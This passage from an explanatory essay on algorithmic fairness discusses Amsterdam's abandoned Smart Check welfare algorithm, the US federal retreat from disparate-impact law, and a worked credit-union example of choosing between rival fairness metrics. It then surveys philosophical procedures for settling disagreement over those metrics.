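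The false positive share also differs from ProPublica's measure, the false positive rate. The figures in the table imply that about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch ones deserved an investigation by the city's standards. If the city had brought the false positive share to exactly 14% in both groups, the false positive rate would have been about 26% for Dutch applicants and 35% for non-Dutch ones. An honest non-Dutch applicant would still have been about a third more likely to be flagged than an honest Dutch one.

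To correct the bias, the city reweighted the training data. Among people in past cases who had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. Among people who had not, it did the opposite. The program therefore learned from data in which non-Western applicants had deserved investigation less often than in the original data. Before the reweighting, it was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag non-Western applicants as Western ones. Afterward, the two rates were nearly equal.

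Other gaps grew substantially, both in how often flags were wrong (the last row) and in false positive rates between full-time parents and everyone else. Lighthouse Reports describes the first of these trade-offs as mathematically guaranteed, which is too strong because Chouldechova's equation allows a program to equalize both false positive rates and the reliability of flags if it misses more of the people it is looking for in one group.

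From June to August 2023, the city used the reweighted program on all new applications. This time it was more likely to flag Dutch applicants wrongly than non-Dutch ones, and women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. It also led to more investigations, which were hardly any better at finding applications that deserved one. The threshold was probably too low, because more than half of the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers had normally flagged about 7% of people. That explains the number of flags, but it remains unclear why the bias changed direction. In late November, the city announced that it was giving up on the program.

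Amsterdam acted as if it shared a standard with its critics. The city had said in advance what the program was supposed to achieve, and stopped the program when it failed.

The council that represents the city's welfare recipients had opposed the project itself, and a different metric would not have satisfied it. Applicants also had reason to object to the investigations, whose harm no error rate captures. A flag allowed an investigator to ask for someone's bank statements, summon them to meetings and visit their home, which can be traumatic even for people who have done nothing wrong. Each metric describes how mistakes are distributed in a search for suspicious applicants, but it doesn't determine whether the city should be looking at applicants with suspicion at all.

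*L'expérience de l'aide sociale basée sur l'IA* (Braun, Geiger and Guo, 2025) reports that the digital rights advocate Hans de Zwart, who had been informally advising the city for almost two years, was shocked when he heard about the plan. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study of benefit recipients in which a right of appeal raised trust in AI only slightly and did not change their basic opposition to it.

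The city could still point out to Smart Check's opponents that caseworkers were already investigating applicants, and that they wrongly investigated women more often than men. If Smart Check had halved the number of needless investigations, its opponents would have had to explain why they preferred the old system. They could have answered that being judged by a machine is degrading, or that the city should investigate hardly anyone, and the city could have replied to both. The pilot failed before the two sides had to have this argument.

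### Two standards in American law

American law has two standards for discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a trait such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a rule that mentions no such trait but affects groups unequally without justification. Parsons Behle's *DOJ issues opinion stating EEOC disparate impact guidelines are unconstitutional* (2026) gives the example of an employer who requires staff to be able to lift 100 pounds. The requirement may exclude more women than men, and is legal only if the business needs it. The Supreme Court accepted the disparate impact standard in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971, and Congress wrote it into Title VII, the employment section of the Civil Rights Act, in 1991.

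A disparate-impact case has had three steps, which Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, sets out:

1. The worker shows that a specific policy causes a significant gap between groups.
2. The employer shows that the policy serves a legitimate business purpose.
3. The worker can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

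The first step is often to compare the share of each group that gets hired, as demographic parity does. The second is to ask whether the policy serves its purpose, and an employer might show that a test predicts good work. The law therefore doesn't require equal hiring rates, but requires employers to give reasons for unequal ones. This matters particularly for algorithms because a program has no intentions. If only intentional discrimination is illegal, a worker has to show that the people who built or used the program intended to discriminate.

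The federal government has been abandoning this standard since April 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to give disparate-impact cases a low priority, as JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026) recounts. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, declared that the employment commission's guidelines on disparate impact were unconstitutional. Other agencies then dropped the standard from their own work:

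- In June, the Transportation Department said it was rescinding part of its civil rights regulations, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026).
- In July, the Education Department stopped treating school policies as discriminatory unless the discrimination is intentional. The old rule had mattered most for discipline, since schools suspend and expel black students more often, as Ma (2026), in *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, reports.
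- In August, the Federal Trade Commission gave up such cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.
- In October, the employment commission's proposal to withdraw its hiring guidelines, which are decades old, was at the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

The statute has not changed. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that workers themselves can still sue employers and bring claims under state law.

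### Argument or replacement?

The Office of Legal Counsel used one standard to argue against the other. It said that disparate-impact liability pushes employers into disparate treatment, because the safest way to avoid a lawsuit is to hire by race until the gap between groups closes. On its reading, the law forbids "only those practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination", so a gap can be evidence of unfairness but is not unfair in itself. Hedden says much the same of unequal error rates. The opinion would also make the second step, in which employers justify a policy, far easier for them. They would need to show only that the policy was rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose.

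The law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson replied in an essay whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). They say that the opinion misdescribes how such cases work, since the statute doesn't demand racial proportionality, and that it offers no evidence that employers have been forced to discriminate. They also say it ignores decades of Supreme Court decisions. The Office of Legal Counsel can't dismiss these criticisms as based on someone else's standards, because it also claims to follow the statute, the Constitution and the courts. The point about employers is factual, and researchers could study whether those who fear such lawsuits hire by race or, as NWLC's *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer* (2026) maintains, choose their tests more carefully.

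Some of the public argument is about the word "discrimination". The New York Sun's *Unintentional Discrimination Is an Oxymoron* (2026) holds that discrimination must be intentional. But if both sides stopped using the word, they would still disagree about whether an employer may keep a lifting test that excludes most women and that the job doesn't require. By Chalmers's test, this is more than a verbal dispute.

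The agencies, by contrast, dropped disparate impact without waiting for the courts to decide whether it conflicts with equal protection. In 2009, Justice Antonin Scalia predicted a "war between disparate impact and equal protection" and urged people to think about how to make peace between them. The Supreme Court did not decide the question then, and by November 2026 Kim and Johnson were still asking the courts to uphold the standard. The agencies gave reasons for their decision, but they no longer require anyone else to justify a policy because of its disparate impact. A worker who sues over a hiring test can still make the employer defend it. But a parent who complains to the Education Department that a school suspends black children more often must now show that the school meant to discriminate before the school has to explain its policy to the department.

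## How should a choice between rival metrics be made?

A government agency can replace one standard of discrimination with another without persuading anyone. An institution that wants to justify its choice of metric to the people it affects first has to find out why they disagree:

- If the dispute is verbal, the two sides need separate words for the things they have both been calling fair.
- If they hold rival conceptions of fairness, they need to argue, adjusting their principles and their judgments about cases until the two fit (reflective equilibrium).
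- If they are negotiating over what "fair" should mean, they need to argue about what the word is for.
- If the options are on a par, someone has to commit to one and take responsibility for it.
- If the disagreement is deep, argument probably won't end it, which leaves persuasion, compromise or a procedure.

People can rarely tell at the start which of these kinds of disagreement they are facing. It makes sense to try the quick remedies first, since exchanging definitions takes an afternoon and setting up a good procedure can take years.

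### A credit union with two models

Suppose a credit union, a lender owned by its members, gets 1,000 loan applications a year from immigrants and 1,000 from people born in the country. Of these, 600 of the immigrants and 800 of the others would repay. Many immigrants have short credit histories, so it is harder to tell which of them are reliable. The credit union can use either of two models:

| | Reliability model | Access model |
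|---|---|---|
| Loans to people born in the country | 800, of which 720 repaid (90%) | 740, of which 680 repaid (92%) |
| Loans to immigrants | 500, of which 450 repaid (90%) | 600, of which 510 repaid (85%) |
| Reliable people born in the country who are refused | 80 of 800 (10%) | 120 of 800 (15%) |
| Reliable immigrants who are refused | 150 of 600 (25%) | 90 of 600 (15%) |
| Defaults | 130 | 150 |

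The reliability model satisfies predictive parity among the people it approves, and the access model satisfies equal opportunity. The credit union's risk manager calls the reliability model fair, but the chairman of a local immigrants' association says it is unfair.

They may only be using the word "fair" differently. She means that an approval is equally trustworthy in both groups, and he means that reliable applicants in both groups have the same chance of a loan. If they disagreed only about the wording of the annual report, they could report both figures under separate names. But if they still disagree about which model to use, the dispute is more than verbal. A credit union that treated it as only verbal would define the two terms, keep its existing model, and perhaps go on refusing 150 reliable immigrants a year without anyone having defended the practice.

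They should try arguing next. Both think a lender should treat like applicants alike, but she considers two applicants alike if the evidence gives them the same chance of repaying, while he considers them alike if both would in fact repay. He could ask whether she would be satisfied if the evidence about immigrants was thin only because nobody had requested their credit records from abroad. She might concede that a lender has to look for evidence before relying on it. She could point out that under the access model the lender makes 100 more loans to immigrants and 40 more immigrants default, which can damage their credit for years. He had been counting every loan as a benefit, and might concede that some are not. They should keep arguing as long as they keep making concessions like these. They may also discover a better model, since foreign credit records could shrink both gaps.

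Suppose the two stop making concessions. Each grants that the other's definition is coherent and that the other has the facts right, but neither will give up the word "fair", because the credit union's charter promises "fair" loans. This suggests a metalinguistic negotiation, so they should ask what the promise is for. If it is meant to assure applicants that their background won't count against them, his sense serves it better. If it is meant to assure members that the credit union lends to every group on the same evidence of repayment, hers does. They can find out who reads the charter and what those people rely on it for. Diagnosing a negotiation too early is risky, because people who think they are only choosing a definition may choose the one that attracts the most deposits. That would be the wrong kind of reason, like the vain art critic's reason for calling a painting beautiful.

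They might conclude that the promise serves both purposes, and then find that neither of them can rank the models. To check whether the models are on a par, they can use the judge's test and ask whether they would still be torn if the reliability model refused five fewer reliable immigrants. If they would still be torn, the board should choose one model, admit publicly that the reasons did not settle the matter, and apply its choice consistently. If it commits too early, it may stop looking for the foreign records that would have made the choice easier. The board also shouldn't resolve the dispute this way if the manager and the chairman are each certain of being right, because it would then only be declaring a winner.

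The disagreement would be deep if the chairman said that nobody may judge an immigrant by a statistical model, and the manager said that lending on any basis except predicted repayment is charity. Asked what would change their minds, he would cite the testimony of families the credit union refused, and she would cite default rates. Each could defend their choice of evidence only by relying on that evidence. They might still persuade each other slowly, in the way Wee describes, if she spent a month with those families and he spent a month collecting bad debts. They could also compromise on a model's error rates, for example by refusing 12% of reliable people born in the country and 20% of reliable immigrants, but they could not settle whether to use a model at all by choosing a number in between.

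Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, argue that these disagreements often have no principled middle ground, and that people take a challenge to their position as a threat to their identity. They designed a chatbot, CONSIDER, that argues the opposing view to help users understand their own values better, whether or not they change their minds. They criticise chatbots whose designers count a user's move from 7 to 4 on an opinion scale as a success, because the user may just be tired or deferring to the machine. For the same reason, a mediator at the credit union should not assume that the chairman has been persuaded if he stops objecting.

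Calling a dispute deep too soon is probably the most harmful mistake, because the two sides stop giving reasons and nobody thinks to ask for the foreign records. Failing to recognise a deep disagreement is also harmful, because the credit union could keep holding seminars while still using its existing model to decide who gets a loan.

### Can the board hedge its bets?

A board that doesn't know which conception of fairness is right might treat this like any other uncertainty. One proposal in the philosophy of moral uncertainty is to give each moral view a probability, work out how bad each option is according to each view, and choose the option with the best expected result:

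expected unfairness = (probability of view 1 × unfairness on view 1) + (probability of view 2 × unfairness on view 2)

Suppose the board is 60% confident that fairness requires equal refusal rates for reliable applicants, and 40% confident that it requires equally reliable approvals. It measures unfairness as the gap between the groups in percentage points. The reliability model has a 15-point gap in refusals, so its expected unfairness is 0.6 × 15 = 9. The access model has a gap of about 7 points in reliability, so its expected unfairness is 0.4 × 7 = 2.8, which makes it much the better choice by this measure.

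This assumes that a point of one gap is as bad as a point of the other. If unequal reliability is four times as serious per point, the access model scores 0.4 × 28 = 11.2 and loses, even though nobody's confidence has changed. The judge who weighed two gaps in a single formula had a similar problem, but her own idea of fairness gave weight to both. Here, each view gives the other's gap no weight, so the board has to get a common scale from outside both views.

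The board could try rescaling, so that the worst model counts as 1 on each view. The reliability model then scores 0.6 and the access model 0.4, so the access model wins with the lower score. With only two models, this amounts to following whichever view is more probable. But adding a third model that nobody wants can reverse the choice. If that model has a gap of 60 points in refusals and 3 in reliability, the reliability model's 15-point gap in refusals is only a quarter of the worst case, and its score drops to 0.15. The access model still scores 0.4, so the board would now choose the reliability model.

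Kinney (2025), in *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms*, gives a more principled argument for adding up weighted scores, though it concerns someone who cares about several measures rather than someone unsure which moral view is true. Kinney imagines one person for each measure of fairness or accuracy, who cares only about that measure, and assumes that if all these people are indifferent between two gambles, the overall assessment should be too. It follows from a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi that the overall assessment must be a weighted sum of theirs.

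One can object that two gambles may look equally good to everyone in advance even though only one risks a terribly unfair result. Kinney replies that this matters when the people are real, but that these people are imaginary and would be "viciously myopic" if they existed. This reply is a little too quick, because a terrible score on refusals would mean that the credit union had turned away real immigrants.

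Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that the formula is a sum and doesn't supply the weights. Kinney leaves those to deliberation, and he warns that a measure with a wide range can swamp one with a narrow range. So hedging can't replace the debate between the manager and the chairman. If she is 95% confident in her view and he is 95% confident in his, averaging their confidence would give the board 50% confidence in each view, which neither of them has.

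### Reasons that everyone could accept

Procedures are meant for people who have to act together before they agree. Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, considers a bank whose software refuses a customer a loan. To be accountable, the bank must justify its decision, and it may face a penalty if the justification is inadequate, but people disagree about what counts as adequate. Accountability becomes a formality if the bank's standards always prevail, while letting the customer's standards always prevail would allow anyone to block even a careful and accurate system.

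Binns's answer is public reason, the idea, revived by Rawls, that rules must be justifiable on grounds all reasonable people share. In an example Binns takes from the philosopher David Estlund, nobody could use Catholic doctrine to justify coercing atheists, even if the Pope had a direct line to God. Some online lenders have looked at how fast applicants scroll through a website and whether they use capital letters correctly. Under public reason, such a lender would have to explain why these habits are acceptable grounds for refusing someone, and people can reasonably doubt that a correlation is enough. Public reason also limits complaints, so a tenant whom landlords used to favour because of his religion can't object when a corrected system stops favouring him.

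Both sides at the credit union can pass the test of public reason, because a reasonable person could accept either equal access for reliable borrowers or equally trustworthy approvals as a ground for choosing a model. The test would rule out bad arguments for each model, but it would not settle which model to use. Wong, in *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness*, similarly thinks that the principles of justice that people of different faiths and philosophies could agree on are too general to settle whose interests come first.

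Wong therefore turns to a procedure called accountability for reasonableness, which Norman Daniels and James Sabin designed for health services that can't afford every treatment. Patients have reasonable claims that a budget can't satisfy together, much as people affected by an algorithm have reasonable claims that no algorithm can satisfy together. Wong adapts the procedure's four conditions:

1. Publicity: the institution publishes its choice of metric and its reasons. Wong adds that it must explain in plain language whom the system will affect and how, or the choice is illegitimate.
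2. Relevance: the reasons must be ones that fair-minded people would count as relevant if they were looking for terms that everyone could justify to everyone else. Including many of the people affected is a way of testing this.
3. Revision and appeals: people can challenge the decision, and the institution can change it in light of new evidence or arguments.
4. Regulation: a public body makes sure that the institution meets the other three conditions.

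Wong credits Northpointe with satisfying part of the first condition, since the company published its metric and its reasons after ProPublica's criticism. Plain language is difficult, however, because two true descriptions of the same result can give different impressions. The credit union could truthfully say that the reliability model refuses reliable immigrants two and a half times as often as other reliable applicants, or that it approves them 83% as often. Ferrara warns that the choice between a difference and a ratio can also affect how unfair a system appears.

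Critics have mostly attacked the second condition, because Daniels and Sabin explain "fair-minded" only by comparing such people to footballers who accept the rules because the rules promote the game. Wong suggests replacing it with the philosopher Gabriele Badano's requirement that decision-makers strive for reasons every reasonable person could accept. Since every choice has losers, decision-makers should look for the option most acceptable to the people who find it least acceptable, and they may not override those people's claims by appealing to overall efficiency.

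A reliable immigrant has a 25% chance of being refused a loan under the reliability model, while no reliable applicant has more than a 15% chance under the access model. Badano's condition seems to favour the access model, unless the strongest complaint comes from immigrants who get a loan they can't repay. Wong concedes that the condition doesn't determine which of two competing claims is stronger.

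Wong thinks a vote would be an inadequate way to choose between rival metrics. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues proposed letting a crowd vote on what information an algorithm may fairly use, but Wong objects that people can vote without giving a reason or listening to anyone else's. Accountability for reasonableness requires people to give reasons and listen to those of others, so they may learn from those whom the algorithm harms.

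### Who has given up more?

Badano's condition compares people's current complaints. In *Fairness as Equal Concession*, van Nood and Yeomans (2021) want to include what each side has given up in the past as well. They start from the philosopher Christopher McMahon's view that everyone who takes part in a shared arrangement gives up something they would have preferred. The arrangement is fair when each person sees their own sacrifice as about as large as the others see theirs.

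Van Nood and Yeomans give the example of a program that detects skin cancer but has learned mostly from pictures of white skin. Every patient accepts that a general tool won't fit their case perfectly, but patients with darker skin give up much more reliability, and many of them have already had worse treatment from American medicine. Van Nood and Yeomans similarly think that COMPAS seems unfair partly because black Americans had already conceded too much in earlier rounds of sentencing, and that the data carry this pattern forward as if it were neutral.

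If the credit union had turned away most immigrants for twenty years, that would be a reason to choose the access model now. The manager could accept this and still ask how many years of equal refusal rates would make up for it. Answering requires comparing old refusals with new defaults, and van Nood and Yeomans deny that anyone can do so from an impartial standpoint. They admit that their account relies heavily on "equality of concession" and that people have to work out what it means in each case. On McMahon's view, competent people with different histories can reach conflicting conclusions, so the process never finishes.

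### Leaving the argument open

The political theorist Chantal Mouffe would not expect the debate over fairness metrics to end. According to *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025), she thinks that people can't reach a consensus without excluding someone, and that democratic politics should turn enemies into adversaries, who share democratic principles but disagree about what they mean. *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X* (2026) explains that, for Mouffe, adversaries can be as angry as they like, as long as each side upholds the other's right to take part.

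A credit union that followed Mouffe would publish the losing side's reasons next to its decision, report both gaps every year, and set a date to revisit the decision. It would not treat the chairman's continued opposition as a failure. Wong acknowledges in a footnote that aiming for everyone's acceptance can lead people to suppress their differences, so the two proposals partly correct each other.

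Disagreement can also help people find the right answer. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, warn of "perspectival homogenization", which happens when the developers of an AI system unjustifiably remove relevant disagreement. They give four reasons to keep it:

- People with different backgrounds know different things, and groups that expect to disagree share more information.
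- People who have worked together to resist a form of oppression may have learned to notice things that others miss.
- Disagreement makes people produce evidence for their own side and look for flaws in the other's.
- Disagreement among informed people is itself evidence that everyone should be less confident.

Their examples are mostly tasks such as labelling hate speech, where a majority vote can discard the judgment of the few people who recognise a slur. But the same reasons apply to the credit union. Suppose the board votes 7 to 2 for the reliability model at its first meeting and records only the result. One of the two dissenters may have known that the software treats a foreign credit record as no record at all. The board would have learned this if it had asked everyone to write down their reasons before voting.

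Fazelpour and Fleisher don't want to preserve every minority view. They also warn against assuming that people understand an injustice just because their group suffers it. An immigrant who has never had trouble borrowing may know less about loan refusals than a native-born debt adviser.

### Does the clash return one level up?

All these proposals require people to agree first on who takes part, what counts as a reason and who may refuse the system altogether. People who disagree deeply about fairness may disagree just as deeply about these questions.

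The credit union could let its members vote, for example, but most of the people it refuses are not members. Wong leaves open whose views a procedure must include, and Binns admits that public reason needs an agreed line between shared and controversial beliefs. Mouffe's adversaries must already share democratic principles. A right to contest decisions would also need an agreed meaning. In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) studied responses to a proposed Australian framework for AI ethics and found that people saw contesting a decision as a way to protect individuals but disagreed about what it involved.

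Wong also assumes that some uses of algorithms are permissible, which the most radical critics deny. Skirpan and Gorelick (2017) argue in *The Authority of "Fair" in Machine Learning* that people should first ask whether it is fair to build a system at all. Researchers had accepted that it was permissible to predict mental health from social media posts, but many Facebook users were outraged when the company was found to be classifying teenagers by whether they felt "insecure" or "worthless".

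The objection shows that no procedure can justify its result to someone who rejects the procedure. But having no procedure has the same problem, because the credit union will then use whichever model its manager prefers, and the chairman has even less reason to accept that. People who disagree about a result can still agree on how to decide. The manager and the chairman might both think the credit union should hear from people it has refused before it chooses a model, and one can find out whether they do by asking them.

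An institution can also reduce how much people have to agree on by making its decisions easier to undo. The chairman may accept a six-month trial of a model that he would never accept permanently, especially if both sides say beforehand what would count as failure, as Amsterdam did with its welfare program. But a family that loses a house because the credit union refused them a mortgage doesn't get it back when the board drops the model. The credit union could reduce this harm by reviewing a sample of refusals by hand every week.

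A right of appeal gives a hearing to people who had no say in the original choice. But an appeal against a single refusal tests only whether the credit union applied its rule correctly. If every reliable immigrant who appealed got a loan, the model would still refuse too many of those who didn't know they could appeal. People also need a way to challenge the rule itself. Mushkani calls this procedural standing, which includes the power to contest or veto a system's categories as well as its outputs. With that standing, the association could demand that the credit union stop treating a foreign credit record as missing.

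Including the option not to deploy a system answers the complaint that a procedure settles the most important question in advance. For that option to be real, the credit union has to decide whether to use a model before it buys one, and people who oppose both models must be able to win. The credit union also has to decide who can reject the system. If any single applicant could veto it, nobody could ever use one, so the credit union might let individuals choose a human decision and give the power to stop the system to a larger body that includes people it has refused credit.

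Watson, Mökander and Floridi (2024) point out in *Competing narratives in AI ethics* that rejecting a system has drawbacks too. If the credit union rejects both models, its loan officers will keep deciding by hand. They too will turn down some reliable immigrants, and unless someone keeps count, the chairman won't know whether they turn down more than 90 a year.
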